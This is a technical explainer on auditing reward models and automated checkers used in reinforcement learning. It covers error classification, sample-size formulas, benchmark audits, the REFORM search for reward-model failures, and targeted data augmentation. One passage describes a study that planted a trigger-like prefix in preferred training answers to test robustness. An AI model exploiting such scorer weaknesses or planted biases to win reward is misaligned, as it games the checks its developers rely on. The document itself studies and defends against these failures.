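The judge assigns each low-scoring answer to one of four groups.

| At fault | When to choose it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The answer fails the task as written | Keep the low score |
| Scorer | The answer is good, and the scoring method failed to recognise it | Correct the method, or make training data for the scorer |
| Task | The prompt, key, tests or environment is faulty | Repair or remove the prompt |
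| Undecided | The evidence doesn't settle the question | Count it separately |

It can be hard to tell whether the scorer or the task is at fault for code, where each problem comes with its own tests. A practical rule is to consider how many problems the correction would affect. A checker that can't parse inequalities will fail on many prompts, so the scorer is at fault. If one problem's tests require a function name that the prompt never mentions, only that problem needs repair.

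Dong and colleagues defined evaluator errors differently, counting any case where a checker rejected a good result, even if the check was specific to one task. Of their 150 failed runs, they judged 122 to be real failures, 16 (10.7%) false negatives and 7 (4.7%) broken tasks, and could not decide on the other 5. The false negatives and broken tasks together meant that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one false negative, an agent correctly listed five posts recommending a single book, and the checker rejected the list. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

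If all 5 undecided runs were also errors, the share of wrong verdicts would rise to 18.7%. Undecided cases can change a result far more than this. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) planned 84 paired tests of whether a verifier detects a change that nobody requested. In each pair, one run did the task correctly and the other also filled in an extra field. Technical problems left 48 pairs unresolved, and the verifier accepted the unwanted change in all of the other 36. Abrich counted the unresolved pairs as neither acceptances nor rejections. Counting them as rejections would have lowered the acceptance rate from 100% to 43%, even though the verifier rejected none of them.

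### Problems that models keep failing

Faulty tasks can be common among problems with persistently low scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

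OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the problem description, so valid solutions without it fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behaviour not in the description. One problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

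OpenAI at one point attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but elsewhere attributes it to faults in the tests, the problem description or both. Narrow and wide tests together account for 54.3%.

SWE-bench Verified is an evaluation set, and OpenAI audited only 138 of its problems, chosen because a model often failed them. The faulty ones make up 59.4% of those 138 and 16.4% of the full set, but the other 362 problems were not examined in this audit. The 59.4% is not comparable with the 38.5% for mathematics, because it is a share of problems and the mathematics figure is a share of rejected answers.

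Three experts had already reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove faults of this kind, but 82 faulty problems remained. This may be because some faults only become visible when a reasonable solution fails. A pass doesn't prove that a task is sound either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

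Repeated failure is therefore a reason to inspect a task, but it doesn't show what is wrong. The problem may be too hard for the policy. Zhang warns that even if several training runs with different random seeds all score zero, they may share one wrong convention. For example, if a prompt asks for halves to be rounded up but every policy uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 2.5 into 2, all the runs will fail correct tests. This can happen because the runs start from the same base model and can inherit the same error from it. A solution that fails the test even though someone has independently confirmed it to be correct is better evidence that the test is faulty.

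### Why the share of scorer errors grows

In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, scorer errors took up more of the rejected pile once the policy improved, although the verifier's error rates ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ stayed the same. For the general case, let p be the proportion of the policy's answers that are actually correct. Correct answers that the verifier rejects make up pρ⁻ of all answers, and wrong answers that it rejects make up (1 − p)(1 − ρ⁺). The share of rejected answers that are in fact correct is therefore

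share = pρ⁻ / (pρ⁻ + (1 − p)(1 − ρ⁺))

The table uses ρ⁻ = 0.06 and ρ⁺ = 0.02. The first value comes from a published figure, cited by Xin, that one evaluation program accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers. The second is an assumption for the example.

| True accuracy p | Rejected, out of 1,000 answers | Correct answers among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 796 | 12 | 1.5% |
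| 0.5 | 520 | 30 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 152 | 54 | 36% |

Written as odds, the formula becomes

share / (1 − share) = [p / (1 − p)] · [ρ⁻ / (1 − ρ⁺)]

If the policy's odds of being correct double, the odds that a rejected answer is correct also double. An audit early in training can therefore find almost no scorer errors among the rejected answers, even though a later audit would find more.

By the same reasoning, if the scorer's error rates are similar across prompts, a rejection on a problem the policy nearly always solves is much more likely to be a mistake than one on a problem it rarely solves. An auditor who mainly wants examples of scorer errors could sample more heavily from the easier problems, as long as the overall estimate is weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

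The formula also helps interpret the 38.5% for Prime Verifier, which is the share of rejected answers that were correct. Xu and colleagues apply this figure to all of the model's responses in their abstract, but the 87,000 false negatives make up less than 9% of the more than one million answers the model wrote. If nearly all the answers that weren't rejected were correct, ρ⁻ would be roughly 10%. This estimate is rough because some of those answers may have failed the format check. But it shows that with a strong policy, more than a third of the rejected answers can be correct even when the checker accepts about nine in ten correct answers.

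Xu and colleagues also tracked false negatives during training. By the end, the checker had rejected at least one correct rollout for 46.7% of prompts in one run and 50.5% in another. Because these percentages are cumulative and cannot fall, they don't show that the checker became less reliable.

### How many answers to judge

To estimate a share s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

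n = 1.96² · s(1 − s) / d²

cases. For a share of about 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 384. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,460 cases, nine times as many. These numbers apply to a single estimate from a simple random sample, so an auditor who wants the same precision for each of five task types needs 384 cases from each type.

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean there are none. If the true share of errors is s, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on s of about 3/n, so 100 cases without an error are still compatible with a share of 3%. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks. The bound for 24 cases is about 12%, above the 10.7% of false negatives in their whole sample, so this result doesn't show that WorkArena's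 checks are better than average.

The approximation is poor for very small samples. Zhang mentions a task on which four programs passed the original tests and none turned out to be wrong. The true error rate for that task could still have been as high as 60%, according to the exact calculation Zhang uses.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent, but rollouts for the same prompt usually aren't. If a checker can't read the answer key for a problem, it may reject every correct rollout for that problem. Abrich tested groups of variants, with each group made from one task template, and all the variants in a group got the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups. Judging three variants of one template therefore gives little more information than judging one.

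Sampling at random from all the low-reward outputs avoids this difficulty if the auditor only wants to describe those outputs. The difficulty remains if the auditor samples prompts first and then judges all their outputs, or wants to draw conclusions about other prompts. In those cases, the auditor should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts rather than individual outputs.

### Grouping the scorer's errors by cause

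Once the judge has found the scorer's errors, the auditor sorts them by cause, because new training data or a new rule has to address a specific cause. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort their false negatives into seven broad classes. The largest was differences in language, such as a reference answer of "any odd number of participants" and a response of "odd". Formatting and notation came next. The errors were also spread unevenly across problem sources. In one set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

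Some of Xu and colleagues' classes depend on what the task requires. For example, they treat 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, and 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7, which is right only if the task allows that much rounding. An auditor should write down rules for rounding, units and missing explanations before judging any answers. Otherwise, training data based on the audit could teach the scorer to accept answers it was right to reject.

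Xin measured some causes without a judge by editing correct reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a checker rejects one of these answers, the rejection must be a false negative. Xin applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some of the edits changed the meaning instead, to test for false positives. Xin excluded answer formats that a checker didn't claim to support.

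The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the answers whose meaning had not changed. Two of them were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings and 74.1% under the other settings. A simple clean-up step before the comparison could probably prevent many of these failures.

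The percentages depend on which edits Xin chose. If a policy never ends its final answer with a full stop, a checker's trouble with full stops doesn't affect training. The edits may include some problems far more often than a policy would produce them, so Xin's claim that the results are a lower bound on the false negatives in real model outputs doesn't follow. The comparison between checkers is also somewhat uneven, because each was scored only on the formats it claims to support. About two-fifths of the reference answers were artificial. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the two best checkers swapped places.

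Rewriting outputs is a good way to test the reward model before training begins, when there are no rollouts to audit. A random sample of low-reward outputs is still necessary to find which known weaknesses matter for a particular policy, and to find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

### When the audit rules are wrong

The audit itself can be wrong, and Zhang documents how much its errors can change the result. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about 3 tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. During training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote 2,821 programs that earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the extra ones. These programs would score low if the extra tests were used as the scorer. Zhang wanted to know how many were actually wrong.

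Two attempts to answer this with a small sample failed. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. In the second, closer inspection overturned the verdict on 6 of 20 programs that the audit had classified as wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules and applied them to all 2,821 programs, excusing a program if an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the task didn't allow, required a different output convention or ran into a resource limit.

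As Zhang found more faults in the tests and added rules for them, the share of programs verified as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. About 600 unchanged programs were no longer counted as wrong. Anyone who stopped at the first version would have blamed the policy for failures that the extra tests caused.

A new rule could only lower the share, so Zhang could not adjust the rules to strengthen the claim that weak tests reward wrong code. Someone who audits low scores and expects to find many scorer errors could take the same precaution, deciding in advance that later changes to the rules may only reduce the number. The final figure would still not be exact. Another fault in the tests could lower Zhang's 47.57% further, and an overly generous rule may already have excused programs that were wrong.

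The 95% interval around this figure is 36.4% to 60.5%, even though Zhang examined every program in the pile. The interval is wide because it accounts for how the figure could vary with a different set of tasks, and programs for the same task tend to have the same fault. A random sample of about 66 independent cases would give a similar margin.

Averaging the share of really wrong programs across tasks, rather than counting every program equally, gives 80.8%. (Zhang overlooks this variant when writing that every variant of the estimate lies within two points of 47.57%.) On a typical task, most of the low-scoring programs were really wrong, but a smaller number of tasks with faulty tests produced a large part of the total. Correcting the tests for those tasks would probably achieve more than training a scorer on examples from all tasks.

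### What repairing the scorer achieved

Xu and colleagues used their false negatives, along with artificial ones, to train TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers that Prime Verifier has rejected. They then trained two policies with Prime Verifier alone and with TinyV added. The table gives the percentage of test questions each policy answered correctly.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV added | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV added |
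|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The clearest gains are on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Results on the other sets are mixed, with small losses in two cases. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which false negatives had occurred, so a random selection would probably have shown a smaller benefit from the repair.

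On the other hand, Prime Verifier also graded the MATH, AMC and Olympiad answers. Training with TinyV puts less pressure on a policy to use the notation that Prime Verifier accepts, so the policy may have lost marks for correct answers. Language models graded the HardVerify-Math answers, which avoids this problem.

Leaving out problems that are hard to check would also avoid many false negatives, but it seems to lower accuracy. When Xu and colleagues trained the same two policies on a different dataset with simple answers, the policies scored only 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than when they were trained on the harder-to-check problems with Prime Verifier. The datasets may differ in other ways, so answer format might not explain the whole gap.

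TinyV increased the computation needed for training by about 6%. It can only turn a rejection into a pass, so any wrong answer it passes becomes a new false positive. That answer is then no longer among the rejected answers, which are the ones the next audit would cover.

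## Searching for good answers that the reward model scores low

An audit can only find scoring errors on answers the policy wrote. If the policy gives a certain kind of good answer once in 10,000 attempts, a random sample of 384 answers has only about a 4% chance of containing one. If the reward model scores these answers low, training tends to make them rarer still. A reward model can therefore underrate a whole class of good answers while the training logs contain few examples of the error.

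The theory of Shang and colleagues suggests that a reward model's errors may not matter during a training run if the policy rarely gives the affected answers. But an answer that is rare late in training may have become rare because the reward model wrongly scored it low. The errors may also matter outside that run, because developers use reward models to rank answers, select data and train other policies, some of which may give these answers often.

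### How REFORM searches

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that deliberately searches for the reward model's errors, separately from the reinforcement learning run, and retrains the reward model on the errors it finds. The paper appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The search starts from a preference pair with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. It looks for a new answer to the same prompt that meets two conditions:

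- The answer clearly belongs to one class: either the kind people prefer or the kind they reject.
- The reward contradicts that class. A new good answer y′₊ counts as a failure of the reward model if r(x, y′₊) < r(x, y₋).

To meet the first condition, Pathmanathan and Huang use a helper, a separate language model that already gives the kind of answers people prefer. The reward model then steers the helper's choice of words:

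1. The helper proposes the k likeliest next tokens. The experiments used k = 5.
2. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of these tokens added.
3. The search picks a token that gives a low reward, with some allowance for how likely the token is.
4. These steps repeat until the answer is complete.
5. The reward model scores the complete answer, and the search keeps it if the reward is below that of y₋.

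If the helper has started to refuse a dangerous request, its five most likely tokens will mostly continue the refusal, so the search can change the response's wording but usually not its class.

A reverse search looks for bad answers that the reward model scores high. It uses a helper model trained on the same data with the preferences swapped, so the helper tends to write the kind of answer people reject. The search picks tokens that raise the reward, and an answer counts as a failure if it scores above y₊.

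To collect training data, Pathmanathan and Huang search only from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that such pairs influence training most. A low loss means a large margin, so the search starts where the reward model looks most reliable, which is nearly the opposite of starting from low-scoring samples. At a loss of 0.02, the margin is 3.9, so a new good answer must score at least 3.9 below the original good answer to count. The search also excludes pairs that the reward model already ranks wrongly.

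### The sign of the fluency term

Picking the lowest reward at every step can produce incoherent text, so Pathmanathan and Huang add a term for fluency. Their 2025 paper prints the rule as choosing, from the k candidates, the token v that minimises

r(x, y₍<ᵢ₎ v) + α · log π(v | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer so far, π is the helper and α sets the weight of the term. The sign causes the same problem as in SEAM's printed formula: with a positive α, minimising this sum favours unlikely tokens, which is contrary to the stated purpose. In a version for a 2026 workshop, Pathmanathan and Huang print a minus sign instead, which does favour likely tokens.

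The table compares the two rules for one token choice. The probabilities and rewards are invented, and α is 1.

| Token | Helper's probability | Reward | With plus sign | With minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.49 | 2.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.20 | **2.20** |
| C | 0.05 | 0.8 | −2.20 | 3.80 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.5 | **−3.11** | 6.11 |

Based on reward alone, the search would pick C. With the minus sign, it picks B, which has a slightly higher reward than C but is six times as likely. With the plus sign, it picks D, even though B and C are both more likely and have lower rewards.

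The code in the paper's appendix uses neither formula. It converts the negated rewards into probabilities, adds a rescaled version of the helper's probabilities, converts the sum into probabilities again and samples a token from them. This favors tokens with high helper probabilities, so the plus sign was probably a misprint.

However, the repeated conversions make the advantage small. If each conversion is an ordinary softmax with the code's default temperature of 0.6, tokens A to D have chances of 24%, 28%, 30% and 18%, whereas the helper alone would pick D about 1% of the time. With five candidates, no token's chance can exceed about 74%, however likely the token is and however low its reward. The code also has no α to strengthen the fluency term. Picking unlikely tokens often could explain why some of the published examples contain garbled words.

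### What the search found

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the search on 512 test examples from each of two sets of human preferences about safety, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails. They compared it with two other ways of making new answers. For random perturbation, they asked a language model to change the answer at random. For attribute-based prompting, they asked a language model to change one quality of the answer, such as its clarity, following *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024).

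They used three measures:

- **Class fidelity:** Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5. The closer the new answer's rating was to the original's, the higher the fidelity.
- **Readability:** This is (400 − perplexity) / 400, where perplexity measures how surprising the text is to GPT-2, an older language model.
- **Success rate:** This is the share of prompts on which the new answer reversed the reward model's ranking.

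For preferred answers, REFORM did better than both baselines, which largely failed to find good answers that scored low. For rejected answers, the baselines also found bad answers that scored high, and REFORM's coverage was incomplete. Raising k to 10 or more found more of these bad answers but made the text less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang give these results in charts without exact figures, and they made only one attempt per test example because of cost.

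The comparison shows that steering by the reward helps, but the baselines were weak. Attribute-based prompting instructs the language model to make a preferred answer worse than the rejected one. If the model complies, the new answer deserves its low reward and reveals no error in the reward model. This flaw can't fully explain why the baseline failed, because the instruction for rejected answers has the same flaw in reverse, and the baseline worked better there. Random perturbation was restricted to English text, whereas REFORM found a multilingual weakness in a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 14B, though not in one based on Mistral 7B.

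A stronger baseline would have the helper write many complete answers and keep those with the lowest rewards. REFORM calculates five rewards per token, or 2,560 for a 512-token answer. If it doesn't reuse earlier calculations, the reward model processes about as many answer tokens as it would in scoring 1,280 complete answers of that length. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report whether the simpler baseline would find as many failures.

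### Whether the answers are really good

The success rate counts every reversed ranking, whether or not the new answer kept its class. Suppose the helper writes 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the reward model scores 18 of the good answers and 9 of the bad ones below the rejected answer. The success rate is 27%, but a third of these successes are bad answers that the reward model may have scored correctly. Average class fidelity doesn't show how many successes are bad answers, because it covers all 100 answers and the bad ones are concentrated among the 27.

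If the reward model is right most of the time, steering an answer towards a low reward also tends to make it worse. A helper trained on good answers limits this effect but can still write a bad one. Developers can also create the helper by steering an ordinary language model with the reward model under test, but that helper may avoid the answers that the reward model underrates.

Three published examples show how hard it can be to judge the class. The table gives the rewards.

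| Request | Reward model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a cyberattack on a bank | Mistral 7B | 3.28 | 2.08 | −1.21, a refusal with misspellings and stray capitals |
| A prank with someone's shampoo | Mistral 7B | 3.23 | 0.73 | −3.56, a garbled refusal |
| The address of the Dark Web | Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.88 | 2.83 | −3.94, a long, rambling refusal |

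The first looks like a real failure, because the reward model scores a description of attack methods higher than a refusal. But the preferred answer also describes an attack, so the refusal would score poorly on class fidelity even though it is the safest of the three answers.

In the shampoo example, the rejected answer suggests dirt or crushed vitamins, with a warning about a possible allergic reaction. The preferred answer suggests glitter. The new answer refuses a fairly innocent request in broken English, and some people might reasonably rank it last. Under the judges' instructions, the model should not comply with the request and a refusal gets the best mark, so the judges would count this answer as harmless without considering whether it was useful.

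Whether an answer is harmless depends on that answer alone, but the test for failure compares it with the rejected answer. If the rejected answer is also harmless, a harmless new answer can score below it without any error by the reward model. The mirror search has the same problem. In one of its examples, the preferred answer, the rejected answer and the new one all describe ways to steal personal data.

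A blind judge should therefore compare each new answer with y₋ before anyone trains on it. Pathmanathan and Huang skipped this step because of the cost of labeling, but they note that another round of human preferences could improve the data.

The partial rewards are a smaller concern. A reward model learns from complete answers, so its score for half a sentence may predict the final reward poorly. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as an approximation and cite earlier experiments in which it worked. A poor approximation can make the search miss failures, but it can't cause a complete answer to be wrongly counted as a failure, because step 5 scores the finished answer again.

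Finally, the search may find answers that the policy rarely writes in the current training run. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model that tolerates odd spelling won't teach the policy to misspell, as long as the policy rarely misspells to begin with. By the same reasoning, underrating misspelled refusals does little harm if the policy hardly ever writes them. Calculating how likely the policy is to produce each answer would help decide which errors to fix first. The search chooses only from the helper's five most likely tokens, so its answers are probably more natural than the adversarial ones that Lu and colleagues tried for SEAM, but the policy may still be very unlikely to produce them.

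### Ranking every one-word answer

REFORM can only find answers made of tokens to which its helper assigns high probability. For one-word answers, researchers can avoid this limit by scoring every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. It scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

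Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. The one based on Gemma 2 put words such as "love" and "wonder" at the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one based on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first and put mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both gave very low rewards to words for minority groups. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" −11.31 and the Gemma-based model gave "blacks" −9.25, each about 2.8 standard deviations below that model's average. The Gemma-based model gave "pathologist" the same reward as "blacks".

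The neutral word "pathologist" scores about as low as "killers" and far below the average token, even though many tokens are fragments that make no sense as an answer. This is suspicious, although the low reward is not itself a false negative, since hardly anyone would call a pathologist the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear too often in unsafe or rejected examples, so the reward model learns to give the words themselves low scores. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require checking the training data, or changing it and retraining the model.

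The reward models also tended to prefer common words, even after accounting for whether a word was positive or negative. The effect was significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing ever" prompt, but in only two for "best thing ever". The two prompts mean nearly the same thing, so the size of this bias seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

The bottom of such a ranking may be less precise than the top. In eight of the ten models, rewards rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Small differences therefore decide the order of the negative words, so when looking for biases, the kinds of words near the bottom matter more than their exact positions. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed this.

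Ranking every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues switched to a search guided by the reward model's gradients. This search does not cover every possible answer.

### Finding the reason for a low reward

Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds examples of failures but not their causes. They label the cyberattack refusal as a case of capitalised harmful words, but it also contains misspellings, and the reward model may give low scores to refusals of this request in general. Scoring the same refusal without the capitals and misspellings would help separate these explanations. If that version also scores below the rejected answer, the capitals are not the main cause.

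Jiang and colleagues make this kind of comparison systematically. They start with two answers that the reward model has ranked and choose one of 15 preset attributes. A language model identifies the words in an answer that relate to the attribute, then uses them to rewrite the answer. A rewrite that reverses the ranking is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual. If making preferred answers less clear often reverses the ranking but making them longer rarely does, the reward model is probably more sensitive to clarity than to length.

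These contrastive explanations are easier to interpret than REFORM's examples, but a reversal isn't necessarily an error, since the edit may have made the answer less clear. The language model may also change more than the chosen attribute, and a fixed list of attributes can miss unanticipated causes, such as the multilingual weakness in the Qwen model. REFORM could be used to find an unexpected failure, and controlled edits could then show which feature caused it.

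Another approach looks for causes in the reward model's internal numbers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines five reward models and reduces biases related to length, uncertainty and position by removing a direction from these numbers. If h is the vector of internal numbers and v is a direction of length 1 associated with a bias, the correction replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The part of h that lies along v disappears, and the rest stays the same. This corrects the reward of each answer without retraining the policy. But the paper reports that a single direction describes other failures poorly, which limits how well this kind of correction can work on them.

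## Comparing targeted with standard augmentation

A SEAM ranking, an audit and a search like REFORM's each produce a list of cases that the reward model seems to get wrong. Developers can then write new training data for those cases, which is called targeted augmentation. They could also make the same amount of data from prompts picked at random. Finding the cases takes computation and labour, so it is only worth doing if the targeted data improves the reward model more than the random data does.

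### Turning a flagged sample into training data

A reward model learns from preference pairs, so a flagged case has to become a correctly labeled pair. In REFORM's cyberattack example, the reward model gave −1.21 to the new refusal and 2.08 to the original rejected answer. The corrected pair labels the refusal as the better of these two answers, which gives a margin of −3.29 and a loss of 3.33.

Training raises the margin of each pair, and the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss determines how hard it pushes:

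push = 1 − σ(margin)

The corrected pair has a push of 0.96, while the original pair has a margin of 1.20 and a push of 0.23. If training continues from the current reward model, the corrected pair's initial push is therefore about four times as strong as the original's. If the corrected pair is mislabeled, its push is equally strong but in the wrong direction.

Developers can also build pairs from existing answers, as Contrast Instructions does. In the earlier example, they would label the ROM question's own answer as preferred and the answer borrowed from the RAM question as rejected.

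Supervised fine-tuning of the policy requires only good answers, so a flagged prompt becomes a new question with a good answer, such as the RAM question with its own answer. Retraining the policy helps even though the reward model made the mistake, because a policy that writes fewer bad answers exposes fewer of these mistakes.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, flags the worst 20%, and makes five new examples for each flagged prompt. Four comparison groups would help the developer interpret the result.

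| Group | Prompts used | New examples | What a comparison with the targeted group tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 2,000 flagged | 10,000 | |
| No augmentation | None | 0 | Whether the new data helps at all |
| Random | 2,000 at random | 10,000 | Whether the diagnosis helps |
| Full | All 10,000 | 50,000 | Whether targeting saves data |
| Thin | All 10,000, with one example each | 10,000 | Whether concentrating the data on a few prompts helps |

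The random group matters most because it differs from the targeted group only in how the developer chose the prompts. The number of training steps should also be the same across groups. Otherwise, a larger dataset may give better results only because the model trained for longer.

All groups should also use the same generator, the method that produces the new examples. *Limited Preference Data?* creates synthetic pairs by changing numerical representations of answers instead of writing text, and reports significantly better results than text-based augmentation, with generation 18 times faster. If the generator can make this much difference, we would learn little about two selection rules by comparing them with different generators.

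Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs and each method is run three times, the difference between the two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.8 points. A real gain of 1 point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Eight runs per method would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

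Finally, the test prompts must not include any that the developer used for selection or augmentation. Some prompts rank low partly by chance, and these will tend to score better next time even if the reward model hasn't improved. A developer can use two test sets, one of ordinary held-out pairs and one of held-out pairs that the selection rule would flag. If a weakness affects 5% of pairs and retraining raises accuracy on them from 40% to 80%, overall accuracy rises by only 2 points. On an ordinary test set of 512 pairs, an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the improvement could go unnoticed.

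### The lowest 20% against a random 20%

The experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closest to this design. For each of the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM scores, they used Contrast Instructions to make five new examples for the policy and five new preference pairs for the reward model. They then retrained both models and ran reinforcement learning with them. They repeated the procedure for two controls, one using a random 20% of prompts and the other using all prompts.

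Selection by SEAM produced better policies than random selection and performed about as well as augmenting everything. The paper shows these results in a chart but doesn't give the numbers in the text. The abstract claims a 4% improvement over "standard augmentation methods" without specifying the control. This is probably the gain over random selection, since the body of the paper describes the results of SEAM and full augmentation as comparable. If the 4% is relative to a score of roughly 5 out of 10, the gain is about 0.2 points.

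The experiment therefore supports the claim that SEAM picks better prompts than random selection. It also suggests that a fifth of the new data can work about as well as all of it. It does not show that targeted augmentation produces a better policy than augmenting everything.

Targeting may save little computation, or even use more than standard augmentation. For 10,000 prompts, it avoids making and training on 40,000 new examples for each model, but the SEAM ranking first requires both models to process 300,000 worse answers. Targeting makes more sense if each new example is expensive, for instance because a person has to write or check it.

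It is also hard to tell why the selected data helped, because Lu and colleagues augmented both models at once. The gain could have come from the reward model, the policy or the combination. Augmenting one model at a time would have separated these possibilities.

The new data doesn't always address the weakness that SEAM finds. The GPT-4 version of SEAM flags prompts on which the reward model overrates flawed answers, such as those with factual errors, but the new pairs contrast the reference answer with an answer to a different question. These pairs teach the reward model to check whether an answer fits the question, which may do little to help it detect factual errors. Adding data for the flagged prompts may have helped for some broader reason, such as the difficulty of their subjects.

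### A standard method with a filter inside

Standard augmentation can be much more sophisticated than adding examples for random prompts. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that makes new pairs from a whole dataset to stop the reward model from relying on artifacts, which are features unrelated to the prompt, such as length or formatting. For example, if 80% of preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer answer.

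The method shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt gets four borrowed answers from two other prompts in addition to its own two answers. Simple rules then supply the labels:

- If one answer belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed, the prompt's own answer wins. This gives eight new pairs.
- If both answers are borrowed, the result is a tie. This gives six new pairs.

An answer borrowed from another question keeps its length and formatting but no longer fits the prompt, so length and formatting become less useful for predicting the label. Labelling pairs of irrelevant answers as ties teaches the reward model not to prefer a well-formatted one to a plain one. Contrast Instructions borrows answers from similar questions, while RRM borrows them at random. A random answer is much less likely to happen to be a good one, so RRM's labels should be more reliable, but its pairs are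 also easier to judge.

Most of the 14 new pairs per original pair could be too easy to teach the reward model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability of preference differed from the label by at least 0.2. For a pair with a clear winner, this means the reward model gave the winner a probability of 80% or less.

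This filter is a form of targeting because it uses the reward model's mistakes and uncertainty to choose the data. The original dataset had about 700,000 pairs, and the reward model checked half of the new ones, which would come to 4.9 million. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs, so only about a third of the checked pairs passed the filter. The main experiments compare RRM with an ordinary reward model and with ODIN, a method that separates length from quality, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

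The table gives the accuracy of both reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points, which the average doesn't show. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why the method doesn't help there, but not why accuracy fell. Anyone who augments a reward model should check each category separately, because a change that improves accuracy in one category can reduce it in another.

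The gain for policies also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues trained policies on preferences from each reward model and compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers. RRM raised the length-corrected win rate from 33.46% to 52.49%, but the uncorrected rate only from 41.07% to 43.31%. The average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. RRM mainly seems to have made the answers shorter without making them worse, as a method against length bias should.

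Another of their experiments shows a good way to test any kind of targeted augmentation. They planted a weakness by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of preferred answers in the training data. They then added the same prefix to some of a policy's answers and had each reward model pick the best answer. RRM picked answers with the prefix less often than the ordinary reward model. Experimenters who plant a weakness know exactly what the new data should repair, and they don't need another judge to check whether it worked.

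### Retraining on the failures that REFORM found

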